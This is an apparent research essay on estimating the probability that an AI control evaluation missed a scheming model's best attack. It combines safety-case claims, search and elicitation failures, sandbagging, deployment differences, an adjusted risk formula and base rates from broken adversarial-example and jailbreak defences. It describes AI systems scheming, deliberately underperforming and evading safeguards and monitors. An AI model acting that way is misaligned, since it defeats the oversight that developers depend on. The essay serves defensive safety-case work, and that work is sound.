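# The probability that an AI control evaluation missed the best attack

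## What a control evaluation measures and how it can miss the best attack

A control evaluation tests the safeguards around an AI system. A red team plays the role of an AI that is secretly working against its developers. The team tries to cause harm despite the safeguards the developers plan to use in deployment, and the evaluators record how often it succeeds. If the success rate is low, the developers can argue that the system is safe to use even if its aims turn out to be bad. The strength of that argument depends on whether the red team attacked at least as well as the AI would have.

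The behaviour in question is scheming, an AI's covert pursuit of aims its developers would reject while it appears to cooperate. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) applies the word to a system that has objectives different from the intended ones, hides them, and plans strategically to achieve them. Some earlier writers reserved the term for deception during training, but Balesni and colleagues also include a system that starts to scheme once people are using it.

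AI control is the attempt to get useful work safely out of a system that might be scheming. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, define it roughly this way, for systems that may be both misaligned and highly capable. The safeguards can include a second AI model that checks the first one's output, human review of suspicious actions, and limits on what the system can access. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, still call the field "nascent".

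A developer cannot test these safeguards just by running the model and watching, because a scheming model could behave well for as long as it suspected a test. A control evaluation therefore measures what harm the model could cause despite the safeguards, regardless of its goals. Balesni and colleagues sketch the process as a contest in which a blue team describes the safeguards and argues that they would hold. A red team then proposes a way the AI could still cause an unacceptable outcome, and a judge decides whether the proposal is fair and serious enough to test. If the test shows a weakness, the blue team must change the safeguards and a new round begins. The contest ends when the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts, though it can reopen after deployment if someone thinks of a new attack. Balesni and colleagues add that nobody has tried this procedure extensively in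 practice.

Red teams usually attack with a model rather than by hand. In the version Dassanayake and colleagues describe, the red team builds a substitute for the deployed model, typically by training it further to carry out attacks, and runs it in a copy of the deployment environment. An attack strategy is a general plan an AI could use to cause harm without anyone stopping it. Each run of the plan is one attempt, and the strategy's success rate is the share of attempts that cause the harm.

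### The best attack found and the best attack available

The main result of a control evaluation is the success rate of the best strategy the red team found. The danger in deployment depends on the success rate of the best strategy available to the deployed model, which may be a different strategy. Both rates are maxima, so an additional strategy matters only if it works better than all the others. Suppose the red team tries 40 strategies and the best works 1% of the time. Finding ten more that work 0.5% of the time would not change the result. But if the red team overlooked one that works 30% of the time, a scheming model would be thirty times as dangerous as the evaluation indicated, provided the model could find that strategy and would choose it.

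In an invented example, a developer puts the probability that its model schemes, s, at 10%, and the best success rate the red team measures, m, is 1%. The evaluation counts as incomplete if m is materially below what the deployed model could achieve. The model's success rate in that case, h, is 30%. Real figures would be hard to defend. Balesni and colleagues, who write the risk from scheming as a product of probabilities of this kind, think that any numbers obtained with current methods would very likely be miscalibrated.

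The example also gives the model only one serious attempt. Balesni and colleagues suggest this is realistic because the safeguards will probably catch a failed attempt and prevent further ones. They acknowledge that in some deployments failures could go unnoticed for a long time. It then matters a great deal whether a probability refers to one attempt or to the whole deployment, because fifty independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds.

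### What a control safety case has to claim

Developers would present the result of a control evaluation as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Dassanayake and colleagues, following a 2025 sketch by Korbak and colleagues, set out two claims this argument needs. The first is that the measured probability of an unacceptable outcome is below the developer's risk threshold, and the evaluation provides direct evidence for this. The second is that the real probability is no higher than the measured one, which the evaluation cannot establish by itself.

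The upper bound depends on three narrower claims. The red team's attacks must be at least as strong as the model's own. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest giving the red team private information about the safeguards to help ensure this, and recording how thoroughly it searched. The safeguards must also work at least as well in deployment as in the test. A developer could support this claim by switching off some safeguards during the evaluation, so that the deployed system has more of them. Finally, the extrapolation from test to deployment must be conservative. It must either allow for changed conditions and an adversary that adapts, or include a safety margin large enough to cover both.

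These requirements are demanding. Dassanayake and colleagues consider AI systems that manipulate employees, and any test of that needs stand-ins for the employees. The bound holds only if the stand-ins are at least as easy to manipulate as the most susceptible person in the company.

The claim about the red team's strength is the hardest to support. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that a red team is better than the AI at subverting safeguards, and they doubt that red teams will stay better than sufficiently capable systems. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask only that the red team be "sufficiently competitive" with the AI at identifying harmful strategies, but they accept that an AI might devise one the red team never considered. Dassanayake and colleagues expect the claim to become difficult to justify once systems are about as capable as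 human experts. A developer who cannot prove the claim can still ask how likely it is to be wrong, and the ways it could be wrong are fairly easy to separate.

### Three ways to be incomplete

A search failure occurs when a stronger attack strategy exists but the red team does not find it. Similarly, a friend asked to try to break into a family's house might test every door and ground-floor window, fail to get in, and declare the house secure, without noticing a cellar hatch with a broken latch behind a hedge.

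Red teams can overlook a strategy because they lack time, access, imagination or motivation. According to Bengio and colleagues, a red team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tested model's access to tools can all significantly influence what it finds. They conclude that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". Balesni and colleagues point out that a serious flaw can delay a release, so a red team whose members would gain from the release has a reason to search less thoroughly. They suggest paying red teamers according to the flaws they find and bringing in outside groups.

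Now suppose the friend spots the weak point, an upstairs window that never quite shuts, but can't climb well enough to reach it, though a fitter burglar could. The equivalent in a control evaluation is an elicitation failure, in which the tested model carries out attacks worse than the deployed model could. One possible cause is the scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Clymer and colleagues think a red team will probably not find the best scaffolding for a task. The model might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues report that experimenters have observed this.

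The friend might also be thorough and athletic but test the house when the family and dog are home, while a real burglar could come in August, when they are away. This is a deployment difference, meaning any difference between test and deployment that makes attacks more likely to succeed in deployment. Balesni and colleagues give several examples for AI systems: human reviewers grow less vigilant after long quiet periods, the working environment changes, or a thief copies the model and runs it without safeguards. Differences that make attacks harder in deployment do not count, because the upper bound still holds.

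After a search failure or an elicitation failure, the developer can no longer claim that the red team's attacks were at least as strong as the model's, and a deployment difference undercuts the claim that the safeguards work at least as well outside the test. Conservative extrapolation is meant to allow for all three problems, but it fails when the evaluation understates the risk by more than the developer's margin.

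If the deployed model receives a new tool that allows a strategy that was impossible in the test, an analyst could attribute the missed attack to either the red team's search or the change in deployment. The simplest rule is to attribute it to the search if the strategy would have worked under test conditions, and to the change in deployment otherwise. Without a rule like this, an analyst will count the same uncertainty twice.

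### Sampling error and validity

None of these failures depends much on the number of trials. More trials reduce sampling error, which the error bar on a success rate measures. In the example, 10 successes in 1,000 attempts would give the measured rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%. One success in 100 attempts gives the same rate but a far wider interval, from almost zero to about 5.4%. With 100 successes in 10,000 attempts, the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

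The number of trials becomes a serious constraint when the harm is rare. Dassanayake and colleagues mention that tests of a model's ability to manipulate people could require 99% confidence that the success rate on each task is under 0.1%. Meeting that standard takes about 4,600 independent trials per task with no successes. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far one result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget and compares eight existing evaluation suites with that limit. The suites were adequate for common kinds of harm but fell several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones.

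A larger budget does not help if the evaluators measured the wrong thing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates reliability, which concerns sampling variation, from validity, which concerns systematic mismeasurement. In the paper's example, researchers compare the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on the old one. Enrolling enough patients could make the difference statistically significant, but it would not show which drug is better. The paper is about jailbreaking, the practice of getting AI systems to comply with harmful requests, but its account of success rates applies equally well to control evaluations. The observed rate estimates an underlying probability, which has meaning only relative to stated goals, conditions and criteria for success.

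A control evaluation is meant to estimate the deployed model's chance of success with its best strategy under deployment conditions. The trials actually estimate the tested model's chance of success with the red team's best strategy under test conditions. If the red team in the example missed the strategy that works 30% of the time, 10,000 attempts with the inferior one would produce an interval of 0.8% to 1.2%, which is too low by a factor of at least 25. Another 10,000 attempts with the same strategy would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

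Kaur similarly argues that a test's value as evidence depends on how well it distinguishes a safe system from an unsafe one, and that a high rate of successful attacks can't replace this. A procedure that would find no problem in either case provides no evidence, however many times the evaluators repeat it.

Scoring can also go wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the judge who marks each attempt as a success or a failure, often another AI model, applies the evaluators' intended standard very imperfectly. A lenient or careless judge can make the measured success rate too high or too low. This problem is easier to address than a missed attack, because the evaluators have the transcripts and can re-mark a sample by hand.

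### When the measured rate is too high

A control evaluation can also overestimate the risk, because red teams often have advantages that a scheming model would lack. Balesni and colleagues list several. A red team can try a strategy, see why it failed and improve it, whereas the model may lose its chance after one failure. The red team can also read the company's security procedures and ask other, trusted AI systems for help, and it may have tools that the deployed model lacks, such as a search engine. With these advantages, a red team might reach a success rate of 1% when the model on its own would have reached a small fraction of that.

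Picking the best result out of many adds a statistical bias in the same direction. Suppose a red team tests 20 strategies 100 times each, and every strategy has a true success rate of 1%. The chance that at least one will show a rate of 3% or more by luck alone is about 81%. Rerunning the winning strategy on fresh trials removes this bias.

The red team's other advantages are harder to quantify. They help more with strategies the red team has already thought of than with one it has missed. They may also be shrinking. Balesni and colleagues judged it plausible in November 2024 that red teams were ahead, when they believed the best publicly known agents could do tasks that take a person up to 30 minutes. Models have become much more capable since, so evaluators need to repeat the comparison for each new system. The probability that matters, u, is the probability that the evaluation is incomplete,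 given scheming. An evaluation is incomplete if the measured rate falls materially short of what the deployed model could do, even after full credit for all the red team's advantages.

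## The risk formula when the evaluation itself may be wrong

A measured success rate of 1% is a good guide to the danger only if the evaluation is complete, so an overall risk estimate has to include the case where it is not. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) address the same problem in scientific reports that give a tiny probability to an enormous catastrophe. They argue that the figure in such a report is the probability of the catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound, rather than the overall probability.

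Write X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. A vertical bar means "given". The rules of probability then give

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, so the reader has to estimate the probability that the argument is flawed and the probability of catastrophe if it is.

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, the reader puts the chance of the catastrophe at one in a thousand. The second term is the product of these two chances, or one in a million, and the first term adds only about one in a billion. The reader should therefore estimate the risk at just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.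 If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. If the reported probability were zero, the reader's estimate would be almost the same, because the second term would not change.

The correction matters much less when the reported probability is moderate than when it is very small. In Ord and colleagues' example, the same small error term might change 10% to 10.001%, or 0.001% to 0.002%.

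The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedicine, which implies that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this range as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many such flaws never lead to a retraction. But biomedical papers are only a rough proxy for safety reports, for which nobody has a comparable error rate.

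### Theory, model and calculation

To get a better estimate of P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The theory is general background knowledge, such as Newton's mechanics. The model applies it to the case at hand, for example by settling which bodies' gravity matters for the path of an asteroid. The calculations turn the model into a number. The argument is sound only if all three hold, so

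P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. Analysts more often distinguish uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about its parameters. Ord and colleagues find that too crude, because it leaves no place for a failed theory or an unnoticed slip in the arithmetic.

Errors in theory, modeling and calculation have all led to wrong results in the past. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity supplies extra heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left lithium-7's contribution out of their model. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

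A theory or model only needs to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for its purpose. Similarly, an evaluation is incomplete only if the best attack is materially better than any the red team found.

A control evaluation can be divided in much the same way. Its theory includes beliefs about how a scheming AI would act, such as the belief that it would get only one serious attempt. Its model, in this sense, is the test, which consists of the strategies the red team tried, the AI it ran them with and the copy of the deployment environment. Its calculations are the scoring and the statistics. Search failures, elicitation failures and deployment differences are faults in the test as a model of deployment, and correct statistics would not reveal any of them.

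### The collider reports

Ord and colleagues applied their method to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole, or a lump of "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into strange matter too. The usual answer was that cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions on the Moon without destroying it.

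An influential analysis put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if it had been destroyed. Their own estimate, which allowed for this, was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw seems to have been harmless.

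The argument that black holes posed no danger went through more versions, which Johnson traces in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction near Geneva, might. Its operator, CERN, argued in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate rapidly, then commissioned new work after a prominent physicist cast doubt on this in 2004. The resulting 2008 paper included other arguments meant to rule out the danger even if black holes did not decay, based on their electric charge and on the survival of dense stars that would have captured them.

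Ord and colleagues thought this layering made the argument much stronger, but they did not think the safety report settled the question. In their example, the world would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, P(X|not A) × P(not A) must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality had a serious error, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument for a value that low. They objected that nobody had done the work needed to estimate the second term, but did not claim that the collider was dangerous.

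Johnson addresses the same problem by putting an upper bound on the collider's risk. He uses error rates from other sciences, which suggest that a safety assessment has roughly a 1% to 10% chance of being wrong, and concludes that the upper bound depends mostly on this chance. The true risk could be far lower, because the collider could be safe even if the assessment were wrong.

### The formula for a control evaluation

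In a control evaluation, X is the event that the model schemes and its attack succeeds, and A is the claim that the evaluation is complete. The formula becomes

risk = s × [(1 − u) × m + u × h]

The expression in brackets is the success rate an analyst should expect from a scheming model. The evaluation is complete with probability 1 − u, in which case the rate is m, or lower if the red team had advantages the model lacks, and incomplete with probability u, in which case the rate is h. Multiplying by s, the probability of scheming, gives the overall risk. Because u is conditional on scheming, the formula can account for a scheming model being harder to test than an honest one.

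The developer in the invented example puts s at 10%, m at 1% and h at 30%. We use 20% as a provisional value for u until there is evidence to set it by. The first term in the brackets is 0.8% and the second is 6%. Multiplying their sum, 6.8%, by s gives a risk of 0.68%. A developer who ignored u would have reported 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. The missed-attack term accounts for 88% of the expected success rate, and it would still be the larger term if u were only 4%.

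Since the first term can't be negative, the risk can't be lower than s × u × h, which is 0.6% in the example. Ord and colleagues use the same inequality in their collider calculation. Suppose the developer improves the safeguards until the best known attack works 0.1% of the time instead of 1%. If u and h stay the same, the risk falls only from 0.68% to about 0.61%. Halving u instead would reduce it to 0.39%.

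An improvement to the safeguards lowers the floor on risk only if it also works against attacks nobody has found. It can also make a previously complete evaluation incomplete. An undiscovered strategy that works 0.8% of the time doesn't matter while the best known attack works 1% of the time. If the developer reduces the known attack's success rate to 0.1% without affecting the undiscovered strategy, that strategy is eight times as successful as anything the red team measured.

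The floor limits claims of very low risk first. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) built a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and they examined scheming as the route to harm. Suppose such a case claimed that the probability of harm was below 1 in 40,000. If s were 10% and h 30%, supporting that claim would require great confidence in the red team, because u would have to be below about 1 in 1,200 even if none of the team's attacks ever worked.

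### Why h is the hardest term

Ord and colleagues consider P(X|not A) the most difficult part of their formula and think people have "very little idea" what value to give it. Its counterpart in control is h, the success rate of an attack that nobody has identified. Evaluators measure m directly, and they can learn something about u from the record of past evaluations or from planted weaknesses, but they can't measure h because they don't know which attack to run.

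The definition of an incomplete evaluation only requires h to be materially above m, and no success rate can exceed 100%. With s, m and u unchanged, the risk in the example could therefore be anything from just over 0.1% to 2.08%. Existing methods for safety cases don't narrow this range much. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the Assurance 2.0 framework has no method for assessing the risk from doubts that remain once the argument is finished. The safety engineer has to judge how a doubt might spread through the argument, how likely the problem is to occur and what harm might follow.

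The collider is a poor guide to the value of h. Even if the physicists' argument contained a mistake, the collider would quite possibly be harmless, since the mistake would not change nature. If a control evaluation is incomplete and the model is scheming, the model is trying to cause harm and could succeed more often than anyone measured. A value of h like the one in a thousand from the first example would contradict the definition here, because it is below m.

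Nuclear power gives some idea of how far real accident rates can exceed calculated ones. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compared engineers' risk calculations with what happened over 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). Even the most cautious of the usual figures implied about one accident with core damage, but there were between three and five, depending on how the three reactors at Fukushima are counted. The engineers' figures also implied about 0.1 large releases of radioactive material, but two to four occurred. Events costing more than $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent as calculated.

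Sornette and colleagues warn that the accident counts are too small to support broad conclusions. Their data on losses, which they consider too unreliable to base policy on, come from 99 events that another researcher compiled from archives and press reports. The three comparisons tentatively suggest that true rates were between 3 and 100 times the calculated ones. The example assumes a factor of 30. Control evaluators have an advantage over the nuclear engineers because they run real attacks instead of calculating a failure rate from a diagram of the plant. But the engineers' calculations covered only unintentional human errors, and a scheming AI would look for the weak point on purpose.

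### How far the true rate exceeds the measured one

An evaluation can fall short by a little or by a lot. A probability distribution over the true success rate allows for this, though a split between complete and incomplete is more convenient. The following distribution is invented to fit the running example, in which the measured rate is 1%.

| True success rate | Multiple of measured rate | Probability | Contribution to the average |
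|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 80% | 0.8 points |
| 5% | 5 | 10% | 0.5 points |
| 30% | 30 | 5% | 1.5 points |
| 80% | 80 | 5% | 4.0 points |

The average is still 6.8%, so with s at 10% the risk is still 0.68%. More than half of that risk comes from the last row, which has a probability of only 5%. So h has to be the mean success rate across all the incomplete cases. A developer who instead used the success rate in the most likely incomplete case, 5%, would get a risk of 0.18%.

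The full distribution also removes the need to decide what counts as "materially" below. If only a shortfall of ten times or more counted, u would be 10% and h would be 55%, and the two-case formula would give 0.64% because it would treat the 5% row as 1%. The full distribution gives 0.68% whatever the threshold.

Software engineers have a similar rule. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who is unsure how often a component will fail when needed. The safety case for the wider system should use the mean of the expert's probability distribution for that failure rate.

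Experts can rarely describe a whole distribution. They may only be able to say, for instance, that they are 99% confident the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Write y for the claimed rate and x for the remaining doubt, here 1%. The most pessimistic distribution that fits the statement puts probability 1 − x on a failure rate of exactly y, and probability x on a component that always fails. Its mean is

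x + y − xy

which can never be less than x. In this case it is just over 1%, about a hundred times the rate the expert claimed. To justify a figure of 1 in 1,000, the expert would need 99.91% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. In the control example, a doubt of 20% about a rate of 1% gives a bound of 20.8%. That is the same as setting h to 100%, and it produces the maximum risk of 2.08%.

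Bishop and colleagues call this bound too conservative to be useful on its own, but it improves quickly as the software runs without failing. An expert who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 0.0005 starts with a bound of about 0.0105. After 50 uses without a failure, the bound is 0.00057. The calculation assumes that those 50 uses are representative of future use and that someone would have noticed any failure. Neither assumption is safe for a scheming model, which could behave well for months while it waited for a good opportunity. A record without failures therefore reduces h much less than it would for ordinary software.

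### Whether the extra doubt could lower the risk

The possibility that an evaluation is wrong should raise an extremely low risk estimate, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues, who are concerned with such estimates, concede that the same doubt wouldn't necessarily raise an arbitrary one, since the true risk could be lower than the measured risk as well as higher. Doubt would lower an estimate close to 100%.

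The same reasoning applies to a measured rate of 1%, although that is far larger than one in a billion. The true rate can be at most 1 percentage point lower but up to 99 points higher. Suppose the red team's advantages were so large that, in half of the complete cases, the model's real success rate was only 0.2%. The risk would fall from 0.68% to 0.65%. The reply is much weaker if the red team often succeeds. With m at 40% and h at 60%, allowing for missed attacks raises the expected success rate only from 40% to 44%, and a moderate overestimate in m could cancel that increase.

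### Whether the doubt can ever be removed

Another objection is that every argument might be wrong, including any argument that the first one was right, so no safety case could ever succeed. Ord and colleagues agree that the doubt never disappears entirely. But a second, independent argument can reduce it, because both arguments would have to fail. This is how the paper on black holes strengthened its case. If two red teams each had a 20% chance of missing a stronger attack, and their misses were independent, the chance that both missed it would be 4%. With the other figures unchanged, the floor would fall from 0.6% to 0.12%. It would fall much less if the red teams had similar training and ideas.

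A developer also doesn't need to remove all doubt. Ord and colleagues accept some if P(X|not A) × P(not A) is small enough for the stakes. A developer with a risk threshold of 1% could accept the example's 0.68%. At a threshold of 0.5%, the floor alone would be too high, and the developer would have to reduce s, u or h.

Some critics worried that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. This reply is little help to a developer whose model might be scheming, because such a model has a plausible way to cause harm and not deploying it would avoid that harm.

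They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk would become about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure. The effect on the control example is smaller because its numbers are less extreme. A developer who was 90% sure that u should be zero, and gave the remaining 10% to the calculation above, would raise the estimate from 0.1% to about 0.16%. A developer who was only 50% sure would raise it to 0.39%.

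## What past security evaluations suggest about how often attacks are missed

The 20% used for u so far is a placeholder. To replace it, an analyst can start with the probability that a stronger attack exists, before considering how hard the red team looked for one. A surveyor does something similar before visiting a Victorian terraced house. If she knows that 60 of the last 100 such houses (her reference class) had damp, she starts at about 60% and adjusts that estimate after the inspection.

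A suitable reference class for a control evaluation is earlier safeguards that looked strong in their developers' tests and that other people later seriously tried to break. The share that failed gives the starting probability. Machine-learning researchers have been recording such cases for years.

### Three re-evaluations

The record of missed attacks begins with image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people don't notice, but the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers have published many defences against adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined the defences accepted at one leading conference that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Excluding two that came with mathematical proofs, there were nine.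 Six failed completely and one failed partially. One of the two that held had made weaker claims than the other defences because its developers had already tested it with a strong attack.

Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen newer defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them. Testing had improved by then but had still missed these attacks. According to the paper, the share of defences tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

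The most relevant results concern language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions that an outsider hides in material the model will read). Attacks broke all twelve and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

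### From counts to a probability

Thirteen failures out of thirteen don't make the next failure certain. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more sensible figure. If k of n past cases failed, the probability that the next one fails is

(k + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule amounts to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary survivor to the record. It follows from assuming that every failure rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely before anyone saw a case. With no cases it gives 50%, and as cases accumulate it approaches the observed failure rate.

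| Re-evaluation | Examined | Failed | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, complete failures only | 9 | 6 | 64% |
| Athalye and colleagues, with the partial failure | 9 | 7 | 73% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 | 93% |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | 12 | 93% |

Nine cases are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. Under the rule's assumptions, the 95% interval around the 73% estimate runs from 44% to 93%.

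The rule also treats each case as separate evidence, which gives the 2018 result too much weight. All seven failures involved the same kind of weakness, so they are weaker evidence than seven unrelated failures would be. Counting them as one failure alongside the two defences that survived would give 40%. Tramèr and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing only one defence wherever two relied on the same idea, but they later found that some of their thirteen could fail in similar ways.

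### Which cases to count

The surveyor could have counted all houses, all Victorian houses, or only the Victorian houses on that street. The examples in a narrower class are more like the case at hand, but there are fewer of them, and there is no rule for how narrow to make the class.

The best reference class would be control evaluations that a second, stronger red team later repeated. Enough of those would make the other evidence mostly redundant. In the three studies, the language-model defences come closest. Image classifiers are a different technology, and are useful here mainly for showing that the 2025 result was not limited to one kind of system. Pooling all 34 defences gives 32 failures and an estimated failure rate of 92%, but the larger sample makes that figure look more precise than it is.

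For attacks that a mathematical proof covers, a developer could reasonably argue for a class with a much lower failure rate, such as defences with such proofs. Few developers could use this argument for a whole set of safeguards, though. Bengio and colleagues report that these proofs can't yet be scaled to large models and hold only if the test matches deployment.

### Survivors that nobody published

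Researchers have more to gain from breaking a defence than from reporting that it held. A team that attacked a dozen defences and broke none of them might never write up the result.

This bias probably affects which studies exist more than what they contain. Athalye and colleagues chose their sample by a rule, Tramèr and colleagues say the results did not affect which evaluations they presented, and Nasr and colleagues picked defences to cover a wide range of techniques. But if other teams had attacked 16 more defences, broken none and published nothing, the full record would be 32 failures out of 50, and Laplace's rule would give 63% instead of 92%. It would take more than 30 unpublished cases of unbroken defences to bring the estimate below 50%, which is almost as many defences as the three studies cover together.

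Re-evaluations can also undercount missed attacks, because a defence that survives one may have withstood only that particular attacker. Nasr and colleagues note that an evaluation can't prove that a defence is robust and can only fail to prove that it is broken. Some of the surviving defences, published or not, may therefore be breakable.

### How hard the developers had looked

Nasr and colleagues found that developers of language-model defences usually tested them against fixed lists of known attacks, or against general-purpose automated attacks run with little computing power. Earlier tests of defences for image classifiers had been similarly weak. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs that a defence only appeared to work, and cautioned that the signs might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues,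 2022) argues that researchers had come to treat the list as a sufficient test, which it wasn't.

A control evaluation should do much better because it has a dedicated red team. The starting probability, however, describes safeguards that have passed only the sort of test their own developers usually run. The analyst accounts for the red team afterwards, by treating its failure to find a stronger attack as further evidence. Also lowering the starting probability because the red team was good would count the same effort twice.

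A red team that only ran a fixed list of known attacks has done roughly what the developers of the broken defences did. Its search provides almost no evidence that the evaluation found the best attack, so the estimated probability of a miss should stay about where it started.

Bengio and colleagues report that bugs frequently escape detection, particularly when a red team has limited access or resources, and that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming produces reliable and reproducible results. If two competent teams examine the same system and report different findings, at least one has missed something. Nasr and colleagues found such a difference between methods. On a selected subset of their cases, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers, as a group, succeeded every time.

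### What counted as a failure

The three studies did not all define a broken defence the same way. Tramèr and colleagues aimed only to push accuracy below the level the developers had claimed, so a modest drop could have counted. If only materially better attacks counted, as in a control evaluation, a few of the 32 failures might no longer count, but probably not many, because most of the thirteen defences were no more robust than an undefended baseline and six of the seven failures in 2018 were complete.

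The attacker's position matters more. In these studies a success was usually one mislabelled picture or one bad response, and the attacker could try repeatedly, often with full knowledge of the defence. A scheming model might have to carry out a whole plan unnoticed, on the first attempt, without knowing exactly how the safeguards work. A safeguard could therefore be broken by the standard of these studies and still stop such a model. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tested nine defences for image classifiers against attackers of varying strength, to see whether defences that fail against an attacker with full access could still be effective against a weaker one.

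This seems to be the best reason for starting below 93%, but the human attackers in the 2025 study succeeded in every case with only limited information and feedback. A capable model working inside a company might also learn a good deal about the safeguards around it.

### When success rates can be compared

An analyst might hope to learn more from past evaluations by comparing their success rates than by counting failures. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. The second is that each success rate is valid, which is necessary even when a rate is used alone.

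Published comparisons can fail the first condition badly. In one they discuss, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. The new method in effect had 392 chances at each harmful request and needed only one success, while the older one had a single chance. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the gap in success rates did not show which method was better.

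The second condition can fail even when the definitions match. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and an automated judge marks 80% of the outcomes correctly for both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, the measured success rate is 46% for one and 60% for the other.

Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, and they warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable across defences. An average of those rates would therefore have no clear meaning. Their figure of "above 90%" is also unsuitable as a developer's value for h, because it describes a different task under different conditions.

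Counting failures avoids much of this trouble, because a single convincing attack is enough to show that a defence can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their argument. The exemption doesn't cover turning the counts into a frequency and using it to make a prediction about a new system, because "failed" then has to mean roughly the same thing in every study and in the control evaluation. That is a good reason to report the 64% alongside the 73%.

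Safeguards may also have improved since these studies. Bengio and colleagues show that the success rates developers report for prompt injections, with ten attempts allowed, fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high. They add that attackers keep finding new methods that work against the best models. The starting probability depends on the share of systems that still have at least one serious weakness, which these success rates do not measure.

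### A starting value of 70%

An analyst can allow for all this by estimating how likely the record is to apply to control evaluations. Suppose the analyst thinks there is an even chance that the language-model defences are a fair guide, and would otherwise have no idea and so say 50%. The starting probability is then the average of 93% and 50%, or about 71%. The running example will use 70%. The 2018 count gives nearly the same figure, but only by coincidence, so it adds no support.

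A reasonable person could defend any probability from about 40% to 90%. At the low end, someone might give the record only a one in four chance of applying, because a scheming model has so few attempts and so little information, and put the probability at 25% if it doesn't apply. Combined with the pooled rate of 92% if it does, that gives 42%. At the high end, someone could accept the 92% and subtract a little for unpublished survivors. Going below 40% would require a specific reason, such as a proof that covers most of the plausible attacks. Going far above 90% would require more evidence than 34 cases, many of them from another technology.

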